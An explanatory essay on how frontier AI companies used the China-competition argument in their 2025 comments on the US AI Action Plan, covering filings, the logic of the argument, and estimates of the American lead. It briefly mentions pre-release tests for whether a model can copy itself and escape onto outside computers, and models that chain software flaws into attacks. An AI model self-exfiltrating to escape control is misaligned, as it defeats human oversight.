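# How frontier AI companies used competition with China in their 2025 policy arguments

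## The 2025 comment process and what the companies had said before

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what a national plan for artificial intelligence should contain. The companies that build or host America's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) sent in requests. Together they asked for relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, different export rules, more electricity and more government business, though no two lists were the same. Companies justified many of the requests with the China argument, the claim that Washington should adopt or drop a policy because otherwise China would gain on the United States in AI. The administration published its AI Action Plan that July.

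### The order and the request for comments

President Trump started the process on January 23, 2025, three days after taking office, by signing Executive Order 14179. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it federal policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave three White House officials (his science adviser, his adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser) 180 days to write a plan to achieve this. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which he had revoked on his first day in office, and to identify anything that hindered the new policy.

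OSTP requested comments on February 6 in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Federal Register, 2025). The office wanted "priority policy actions" that would keep America dominant and stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. It suggested about twenty topics, including chips, data centers, energy, open source, intellectual property, procurement and export controls. Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages by March 15.

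The administration had therefore made its views known before companies filed their comments. The White House's invitation to comment, *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), called the plan a first step toward "American AI dominance", and OSTP's notice blamed Biden's order for holding back innovation. A company that complained about regulation was agreeing with the administration. Neither the order that called for the plan nor the request for comments contains the word "China", so the filers brought it up themselves. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, surveyed the comments by theme and found worry about China's progress in nearly every submission it covered, a group that included think tanks as well as companies.

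NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, has 10,068 of them on its archive page, *Comments Received in Response to*, after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. The White House released them in April. By comparison, Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 326 comments in a 2024 federal consultation on AI models that anyone can download, including 241 from individuals and 30 from firms.

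A filing of this kind has little legal weight. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the better-known procedure, in which an agency proposes a binding rule and must by law consider the comments before it issues a final one. OSTP, which was not writing a rule, promised only to take the comments "into consideration". It also kept the right to reuse their text without attribution, which makes it hard to prove that any sentence in the later plan came from a particular company. Filers were told to leave out confidential business information, so companies could not use private data to support claims about their lead over Chinese rivals.

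OSTP encouraged "concrete AI policy actions" but did not ask for evidence. Tran and colleagues analyzed 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI dockets and found that, in comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than the other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. A corporate filing is therefore good evidence of what a company wanted and which reasons it thought would persuade this administration, but much weaker evidence that those reasons are true.

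### DeepSeek R1

The filers had a recent example of Chinese competition to cite. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released its first model of this type, o1, only the previous September. DeepSeek also published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025). The developers first trained a trial version by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones. The rewards came from simple automatic checks, such as whether a final answer matched the known one or whether code ran. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) highlights as the main result that reasoning ability could arise this way without human-written solutions to imitate. The trial version wrote poorly and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added thousands of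 examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to make R1.

R1 was also an open-weight model, which means its developer published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run such a model. Companies often call these models "open source", though they may not release the training data.

Commenters used the DeepSeek release to support different and sometimes conflicting requests. OpenAI cited it as a sign that the American lead was shrinking. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, noted that DeepSeek's openness was already making it the preferred choice of many developers in Africa, and concluded that the government should leave American open models alone. The think tank also said that export controls were hurting American firms without slowing China much, while Anthropic pressed for action against chip smuggling.

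### What the companies sell

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to closed models. In written testimony to Congress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, its partner and investor, partly to protect its intellectual property (Altman 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). Customers paid for a subscription to ChatGPT or connected their own software to the models through a programming interface. A business like that needs chips, power and a great deal of text to train on. It is directly affected by any law that puts duties on the developers of large models, and it competes with any capable free model from abroad.

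Meta had instead built its AI strategy on letting people download its Llama models for research and commercial use, under a license that forbade certain uses. It generally did not release the training data. A limit on publishing model weights would hurt Meta more than any other rule. But in a 2024 filing, Meta told the government that releasing a model might not always make business sense, given estimates that training the next generation would cost more than $1 billion.

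Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power from their data centers. They earn money regardless of whose model is running, and Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds were hosting Llama for government customers by late 2024. They also sell abroad, so they care about where American chips may go. Google, which also develops its own models, objected in its filing to "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", as Just Security noted.

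This gives each company a reason to prefer one version of the China argument to another, but it does not make the company's arguments wrong.

### Positions in 2023 and 2024

Two years earlier, Altman had been asking for regulation. On May 16, 2023, a senator on a Judiciary subcommittee asked him and other witnesses what reforms they would make if they were in charge. Altman first proposed a federal agency that would license developers of models above a set level of capability and could revoke their licenses if they broke safety standards (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that models must pass before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. In his written testimony, which was a little softer, he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold. Not everyone in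 the industry agreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, saw no need for a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

China also came up at that hearing. Senator Lindsey Graham argued that controls would never quite work unless somebody dealt with "the China part of it", and Altman replied that there had to be standards with global effect. In that exchange, China was a reason for more regulation with a wider reach. Later Senator Peter Welch asked what dangers a new agency might bring, and Altman's first answer was that it could slow American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress." He added that the burden should fall on leaders such as OpenAI and Google and should spare startups and open-source projects. Altman, who wanted a regulator, was thus already using the China argument in 2023 as a warning about how to regulate.

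Meta came to the argument differently, through the debate over open-weight models. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked for views on the risks and benefits of these models. Meta submitted a 48-page response that March. Its central claim was that limits on open models would make the United States "cede its pole position in AI leadership and innovation". Meta argued that other countries would fill the gap with models that might not reflect American values.

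For most of that filing, Meta refers to the rival only as "other countries", and it mentions China through examples. Its footnotes list models from Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, next to one from the United Arab Emirates. In the body of the filing, Meta says that American rules aimed at Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, made American firms wary of working on 5G mobile network standards where Huawei was present, and that this helped Huawei to dominate until the government clarified the rules. The example is well chosen because it involves a measure against a Chinese company backfiring on Americans, but it is an analogy and does not establish that limits on publishing weights would work out the same way.

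Meta also urged the government to fund the work under Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked ten months later. It especially wanted funding for the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested frontier models. Meta wanted bipartisan federal legislation to set consistent standards across the country, but advised against rushing into binding law.

By November 2024, Meta was explicitly naming China. That month, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Llama was open to American defense and national security agencies and their contractors. He warned that China and other competitors were "investing heavily to leap ahead of the U.S." with their own open models, and that one global standard for open models was likely to emerge whether or not America took part. DeepSeek's R1 appeared two months later and gave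 Meta a famous example for this argument.

### The change of message in March 2025

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described the new approach in an interview in March 2025, while the White House was still collecting comments. Axios wrote in *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* that the leading companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking confidently about the policies they needed to keep growing and beat China. OpenAI's memo to the White House, which Axios had seen early, made five main requests, three of which depend on legal terms.

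OpenAI made five requests. It wanted preemption, meaning that federal law would override state AI laws. It wanted balanced export controls. These American rules restrict the sale or transfer of technology to other countries, and in AI they chiefly concern advanced chips and, in some proposals, model weights. It wanted AI developers to go on relying on fair use, a doctrine of American copyright law that permits some uses of a protected work without the owner's permission and that courts apply case by case. It also asked for investment in infrastructure and more use of AI by the government.

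Lehane said the shift happened because people had learned more about the technology and companies had become comfortable with releasing it responsibly. "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity," he said. The interview also supports a plainer explanation, that the audience had changed. Lehane said he had been at the White House the week before and had held many meetings with officials. "Our work stream is intersecting with where the administration is going," he said. Both explanations can be true. The public filing and these meetings were parts of a larger effort, most of which left no document for outsiders to read.

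Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and that AI safety, which he had raised dozens of times in 2023, was notably absent. The setting accounts for some of this contrast, because the senators had called the 2023 hearing to discuss rules for AI and the 2025 one to discuss winning a race with China, and witnesses mostly answer the questions they are asked.

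### The AI Action Plan

The 180 days ran out on July 22, 2025, and the White House published the plan the next day. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) gives the plan's title as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" and its aim as American supremacy in the race with China. The January order had not named China, but competition with it now framed the whole policy. This does not prove that the companies were responsible for the framing, since an administration set on dominance had little need of their help to focus on China. David Sacks, Trump's adviser for AI and crypto, developed the plan with OSTP, according to Good Morning America (2025), and it contains more than 90 federal actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan guides federal agencies but cannot by itself cancel a state law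 or settle what copyright allows, so the companies still needed Congress and the courts for those.

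## How the China argument is built and how much each company used it

Written out in full, the China argument has five steps:

1. The United States and China are in a race to lead the world in AI.
2. The American lead is small.
3. Losing the race would be very bad for the United States.
4. Policy X slows American firms more than Chinese ones.
5. The government should therefore drop policy X, or fund its opposite.

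The first three steps are claims about the world that do not mention any policy, so a company can reuse them for every request, and companies that disagree about policy can share them. Only the fourth step connects the race to a particular request, so it changes each time. X may be a state law on AI safety, a court ruling on copyright or a slow permit for a power line. Someone who accepts that the race is real, close and important still has to ask whether a given policy affects who wins.

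Some arithmetic shows what the fourth step requires. Suppose that American developers are L months ahead, and that policy X would delay them by a months and Chinese developers by c months. The lead becomes L − a + c. The policy shrinks the lead only if a is greater than c, so showing that it burdens American firms is not enough. China overtakes only if a − c is greater than L. If the United States is six months ahead and a rule delays its firms by two weeks and Chinese firms not at all, the lead is still five and a half months. Policy X also has a purpose, such as paying authors or catching dangerous models, and the fifth step follows only if the lost time matters more than that purpose.

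Requests for export controls reverse the comparison. Anthropic (2025) asked for tighter limits on chip sales because, in its view, they "slow adversarial development of powerful AI". The company claims that c is greater than a and concludes that the government should adopt the policy.

### Shared premises, opposite requests

Most of these companies accepted the first three steps in some form. Lehane (2025), who signed OpenAI's filing, wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called the lead "not assured". Meta told the White House that open models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", according to *America crafts an AI action plan*, a Platformer newsletter column on the filings. Anthropic differed a little on the second step. It wrote that export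 controls had already held rivals back and could widen the American lead, which it did not call small.

The companies used the word "race" less often than the debate around their filings would suggest. OpenAI and Google each used it once in their main text, and Anthropic used it only in the title of a news article it cited. They wrote mostly of America's "lead" or "leadership", which only implies a race.

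Meta and Anthropic both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but they asked for different policies. Meta argued that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race and let companies such as DeepSeek set the standard for the world. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights". Their shared goal does not settle which policy is better, because they disagree about the effects of publishing weights, particularly whether it spreads American technology more than it helps Chinese developers.

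Anthropic used DeepSeek's R1 to argue for government testing of powerful models. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs technology startups, instead wrote that R1 showed how "failing to prioritize competitiveness" may slow American AI and let other nations catch up (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*). R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a strong reasoning model, but it did not show that American rules had held American companies back. a16z needed that second claim to support its case against regulating how developers build models.

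### OpenAI's copyright request, step by step

Lehane came closest to making the whole argument in one place when he wrote about copyright. OpenAI wanted to keep training models on copyrighted work under the fair use doctrine, and one paragraph of the filing begins with DeepSeek and ends with the United States losing to China.

He first writes that DeepSeek's rapid advances show that America's advantage in frontier AI is "far from guaranteed". His opening pages had already described the Chinese Communist Party as the opponent in this race, "determined to overtake us by 2030". He then argues that Chinese developers will have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted data, while American companies may be "left without fair use access". If both happen, he writes, "the race for AI is effectively over" and America loses. OpenAI therefore asked the government to follow the lawsuits over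 AI training and intervene where it saw important principles at risk. It also wanted Washington to stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American firms.

The half about China is a prediction that Lehane infers from the Chinese state's support for important industries. He cites no evidence on how Chinese developers obtain their data. It is still a reasonable guess, and it helps his case because if American copyright law does not slow Chinese developers, then c is zero, and any delay the law causes American developers reduces the lead by the same amount.

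The half about America is weaker, because a company that loses fair use can still get data by buying licenses, using material whose copyright has expired or training on text that owners have agreed to share. The delay then depends on what licenses cost and how long they take to negotiate. Platformer's columnist, who was open to some fair use claims, called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose if its companies had to pay.

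Lehane's conclusion also goes further than his premises. The race would be "effectively over" only if the delay were longer than the whole American lead, and he estimates neither. A weaker claim, that losing fair use would shrink the American lead, would fit what he wrote much better. It would give a government less reason to act, since officials would have to weigh a partial loss against the interests of authors and publishers.

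### "Democratic AI"

OpenAI's filing uses the phrase "democratic AI" to describe what America would lose if China won. Lehane defines it as AI "shaped by the democratic principles America has always stood for" and contrasts it with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". He lists three of these principles, taken from an earlier OpenAI policy paper. The first is a free market with fair competition. The second is that developers and users should be free to work with AI tools as they see fit, in exchange for following "common-sense technical standards" and being held accountable when they don't. The third is that governments should not use AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. None of the three mentions elections or gives the public a say in how companies build AI.

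The phrase appears about fifteen times, and its meaning shifts. Under the definition, whether a system is democratic depends on how its makers, its users and governments behave. In the section on export controls, "democratic AI systems" are products that the United States and its partners sell but withhold from China. Countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" could join the group with the easiest access to American technology. This second meaning makes selling more American AI and spreading democracy the same goal, which benefits a company that sells American AI.

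The phrase reflects a real difference. Lehane points out that Chinese law can oblige DeepSeek to hand over user data, and that the Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate its models. A foreign government choosing a supplier would have reason to care about both. But the difference is in who can give the supplier orders, which has little bearing on whether, say, California should be able to regulate OpenAI.

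Lehane does try to connect the two. He writes that people need "freedom of intelligence", meaning the freedom to use and benefit from artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks). He says in a single sentence that this freedom needs protection from both "autocratic powers" and "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

### The filings compared

The table shows how seven filers referred to China and what they mainly wanted. PRC stands for the People's Republic of China and CCP for the Chinese Communist Party. The counts include compounds such as "PRC-based" but exclude web addresses. The requests listed for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, a roundup of the comments by the business news site PYMNTS. The minimum lengths come from page references in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy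 School study by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025).

| Filer | Date in 2025 | Length | References to the rival | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 13 | 15 pages | PRC 19, CCP 12, DeepSeek 8, China 3 | Federal override of state AI laws; fair use for training; easier exports to friendly countries; money and permits for infrastructure; faster government purchasing |
| Anthropic | March 6 | 10 pages | PRC 0, CCP 0, DeepSeek 2, China 4 | Government testing of powerful models; tighter chip controls; better security at AI labs; 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027; AI across the government |
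| Google | March 13 | 12 pages | PRC 0, CCP 0, DeepSeek 0, China 2 | Energy and permits; "balanced" export controls; federal override of state laws on frontier models; access to training data; action against restrictive foreign rules |
| Meta | By March 15 | At least 12 pages | Names China and DeepSeek | No limits on open models; government use of open models; an executive order declaring training on public data fair use; relief from differing state rules |
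| Microsoft | By March 15 | At least 14 pages | Names China beside Iran, North Korea and Russia | A stronger grid and faster permits; access to publicly funded data; training for workers; laws against deepfake fraud |
| Amazon | By March 15 | At least 6 pages | Writes of "AI leadership" | Nuclear power and transmission lines; training for workers; cloud and AI in federal agencies; international standards |
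| a16z | By March 14 | At least 8 pages | China 2, DeepSeek 1 in its published summary | Federal lead in regulating models; rules for harmful uses only; copyright law that permits training; public computing resources for startups |

OpenAI used the four names 42 times in 15 pages, Anthropic six times in 10 pages and Google twice in 12. "PRC" and "CCP" account for 31 of OpenAI's 42 references, and neither abbreviation appears in Anthropic's or Google's filing. By writing "CCP", OpenAI presents the opponent as a ruling party instead of a country, which suits a filing about democratic and authoritarian AI.

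Of the 42 such references in OpenAI's filing, 24 are in the five-page opening letter. The section on export controls has ten, the copyright section five, the infrastructure section two and the government purchasing section none. The section on state laws has only one, which concerns economic espionage. Lehane's claim that state laws give China an advantage appears in the opening letter, in a list of China's strategic strengths. The detailed proposal on state laws contains a warning about America's "leadership position" but no explanation of how China gains.

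Word counts are an imperfect measure of how much a company relied on the argument. Anthropic named China only four times, but it often wrote "adversaries" instead, and it devoted more than a page to export controls plainly aimed mainly at China. Companies may also have mentioned China often because of their audience. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) noted that administration officials had made clear that beating China was a major priority.

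Word counts are also easy to get wrong. Platformer reported that the word "safety" appeared just once in OpenAI's filing and once in Google's. The figure for Google is right, but OpenAI used the word three times. One use is in the name of the AI Safety Institute. The other two are in the export section, where OpenAI wanted American officials to represent companies' interests in "safety and security standards bodies" and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies". The column's broader observation still holds, since three uses in 15 pages is very few for a company whose chief executive had asked Congress for mandatory safety tests in 2023.

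### Google's requests without China

Google asked for much of what OpenAI wanted, including federal override of state laws on frontier models, freedom to train on copyrighted material, looser export rules, more energy and faster government purchasing, but it cited China to justify hardly any of these requests. It described "a global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy, without naming the competitor. The public summary on Google's blog uses almost the same phrase and does not mention China.

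Google's filing mentions China twice, both times in a passage on patents. Google wanted to preserve inter partes review, which lets a company ask the US Patent and Trademark Office to re-examine a granted patent. It wrote that foreign entities, including some in China, held a growing share of AI patents, and that the number of new US patents granted to China had risen by more than 30 percent in a year. Google argued that foreign owners could use wrongly granted patents to block American AI companies.

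This is a small China argument of its own, and its fourth step is more specific than most because Google identified both a way for a foreign rival to slow American firms and a procedure that would prevent it. But the 30 percent figure covers patents of every kind, so it does not show how many AI patents Chinese owners hold, or how many of those the patent office should have refused. Google acknowledged that American companies, itself included, held many AI patents, so the review procedure would also help Google against American patent owners.

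Elsewhere Google gave ordinary business reasons. It said that a patchwork of state laws would slow AI development, and that without copyright exceptions developers would face long and unpredictable negotiations with data holders. An official can judge whether these claims are right without any view about China, so Google's filing shows that the requests do not depend on the China argument. For the companies that did use the argument, one test is to ask what the reference to China adds to the business reasons.

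Google's complaints about other countries were mostly about their regulators. It objected to overly broad disclosure rules, such as those the European Union was considering, and to governments that might make American developers repeat safety tests before selling a model. It proposed that a developer's home government test the most capable models and that other countries accept the results. Google sells its services around the world, so these rules may have been a more immediate concern than Chinese competition.

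### Leadership in general at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon used a looser version of the argument. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified alongside Altman at the Senate hearing in May 2025 and adopted the term "AI race" from the committee's notice. In *Winning the AI race*, he told senators that the race required "both innovation and diffusion" (the spread of a technology through the economy) and that a country could "win a lap but lose the race".

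Microsoft's filing fits the view that the country that uses AI most widely will win, which makes training workers and building data centers ways to compete. According to a summary that Axios saw, the company wanted investment in infrastructure and skills, faster permits for data centers and energy projects, and support for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. China's role is more explicit in the filing's discussion of defense. According to Carvão and colleagues, Microsoft listed China with Iran, North Korea and Russia as a source of emerging threats and recommended that defense and intelligence agencies adopt American models.

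When the White House published its plan in July, Amazon said the country had to prioritize energy and infrastructure for data centers to keep "global leadership in AI." It added that it had invested more than $156 billion in data centers and supply chains since 2011. In its March filing, Amazon had also argued that leadership in national security required sustained investment in computing for government and classified work. Amazon sells that kind of computing, including a cloud service for top-secret data.

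Arguments this general are hard to dispute. Data centers need electricity, and a country without enough of it will have fewer data centers. But neither company had to show that a particular American rule gives China an advantage, and the goal of "leadership" does not determine how much generating capacity to build or who should pay for it.

Meta's language was much sharper and stayed that way after the administration's plan came out. In Axios' *Inside the AI race*, an interview that Meta paid for, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Chinese were "all in on AI" and would invest a trillion dollars by 2030. "This is a real race," he said. He praised the plan for removing obstacles to investment in energy and to the use of data.

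### The Harvard study

Carvão and colleagues tried to describe the attitudes of all the commenters, not just the largest companies. They closely read 45 filings, 16 from big technology companies and the rest from smaller technology firms, venture capital firms, industry associations, other businesses, universities and advocacy groups. They then used a language model to sort the full set of comments. It discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague and divided the remaining 9,583 into 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society".

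The model also gave most comments a primary and a secondary label from a list of six "worldviews". Accelerationists want speed and few rules, while responsible AI advocates stress fairness, transparency and accountability. Open AI innovators favor open models and shared data. Safety advocates worry most about catastrophic risks, and public interest advocates about rights and equal access. National security hawks see AI as a strategic asset in competition between states.

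The study found that industry broadly agreed on American leadership and light regulation but disagreed about how to pursue them. Carvão and colleagues placed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the accelerationists, and Microsoft and IBM among the responsible AI advocates. They considered Anthropic the most vocal safety advocate, and classed Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as national security hawks. The venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly. Civil society groups wrote more about discrimination, civil liberties and remedies for people harmed by AI, and tended to welcome the state laws that companies wanted the federal government to override.

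The close reading is useful but contains some mistakes. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but in its published filing, Anthropic wrote that such a theft could "significantly harm" the regime. They also say Amazon sees open models as a vulnerability, but the line they cite is about AI and cyber defense and does not mention openness.

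The machine sorting is harder to rely on. The researchers first compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which agreed on the type of institution about 99 percent of the time and on the worldview about 85 percent of the time. They chose Gemini because it cost less, then rewrote the instructions to reduce errors, so the 85 percent comes from an earlier version of the method. Both models may also have made the same mistakes, and the paper reports no test against a sample labeled by people.

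The final instructions create a bigger problem for studying the China argument. Carvão and colleagues gave the model typical phrases for each worldview, listing "compete with China" and "maintain global dominance" under accelerationist, and "global technology race" and "strategic advantage" under national security hawk. They also instructed the model to label a comment as hawkish if it emphasized American leadership in international competition, including talk of a global AI race. The same argument could therefore receive either label, depending on its wording. Allowing two labels per comment reduces the problem, since a comment could receive both. But the results still cannot show how many commenters used the China argument, or separate those who wanted fewer rules because of China from those who wanted stricter controls for the same reason.

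The comparison between industry and civil society also needs care, because the second group consists mostly of private individuals. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a think tank's analysis of the same comments, found that 9,313 came from individuals. More than 90 percent of those were very short, negative and without substance, and about 95 percent concerned AI and copyright. IFP identified only 721 comments, all from organizations, as likely to contain substantive policy ideas. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, examined 755 comments from organizations and found them split between those that shared the administration's focus on innovation and leadership and those that wanted more federal safeguards. That gap is narrower than a comparison of 16 technology companies with thousands of individual commenters would suggest.

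IFP also used a language model, but had it extract 4,784 recommendations and sort them by topic. IFP found that the developers of frontier models concentrated on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Sorting by topic avoids the overlap between Harvard's labels, but it leaves out the reasons given for each recommendation. A request for more power plants counts as infrastructure whether the company justified it by competition with China or by the price of electricity.

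## Whether there is a race and how narrow the American lead is

Early in 2025, Lehane told Brunswick Review, a communications consultancy's magazine, that only the United States and China could build AI at scale. He called the contest between them "a zero-sum game". He said about $175 billion was waiting to be invested in infrastructure around the world, and that it would go to either American-backed or Chinese-backed projects. He also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins this contest wins the world, and said he agreed.

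Soon after warning the White House that America's lead was shrinking and that China was determined to overtake it by 2030, Lehane said on stage that "whoever ends up winning ends up building the AI rails for the world", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane*. This is a serious argument, because a country that builds its hospitals and ministries on one supplier's technology finds it hard to switch, and the supplier's home government gains influence there. Lehane cited Huawei as a precedent. He expected China to spread its AI in the same way, by pressing countries to adopt it if they needed money from Belt and Road, China's program for financing infrastructure abroad.

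Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more concerned with military power. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he predicted that companies would build AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and that this would take millions of chips. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China got them too, he argued, both countries would have such systems, and China could probably direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. He added that the goal was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

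Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds a second reason for wanting a lead, arguing that being 12 to 24 months ahead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for powerful AI. It also argues that a close contest pushes developers to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have had first use of it.

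### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually express the gap in months. They take the best Chinese model and work out how much earlier an American model first reached the same level. The answer depends heavily on how they measure that level.

Estimates varied when the companies were writing their filings. In an interview before R1 came out, Lehane told Brunswick Review that America was between six months and three years ahead. Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one there fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. People vote for the answers they like, so a small gap on that site is compatible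 with a larger one on difficult work. Still, Lehane's description of the lead was reasonable on the evidence of the time.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into a single index. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Its data included models from as late as December 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored 145. An April version of OpenAI's o3 scored 147. The margins of error on those two scores overlap, so the estimated gaps in months are approximate.

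The US government makes its own estimates through the former AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

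where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the American and Chinese trends.

V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A gap of that size means GPT-5.5 has a roughly 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

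DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro solved 97 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 100 percent. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The private results deserve more weight because developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and the questions sometimes leak into training data. CAISI also committed to its set of tests in advance. But it belongs to one of the two competing governments, and outsiders cannot rerun a private test.

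Moonshot's next big release, Kimi K3, cast doubt on these estimates. It came out on July 16, 2026, and ranked third in the world on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead of six to 12 months that American officials had relied on might be gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

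A week after the release, British and American government testers published results on how well K3 could attack computer systems. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. The testers called their findings preliminary, and cyberattacks are only one skill, but gaps this large show that K3 had not fully caught up.

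K3 did not keep its ranking either, falling to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, wrote that it ranked fourth and that Artificial Analysis expected it to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to three. But on December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. Either the leading American models improved a great deal in six weeks or the two writers were comparing different things.

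Some analysts give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, measured it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent. These percentages cannot be converted into months, because the last few points on a test can take longer to gain than all the earlier ones.

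Later estimates in months are less dramatic. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for open-weight models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open models with closed ones, and some open models are American, so its figure does not directly measure the American lead over China.

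In late 2026, the American lead seems to be four to nine months, with six a reasonable middle estimate. In January 2025, Amodei estimated it at seven to ten months. OpenAI was therefore right that the lead was not wide and probably right that it was narrowing, though it has narrowed unevenly and sometimes widened again within weeks.

### Chips, electricity and customers

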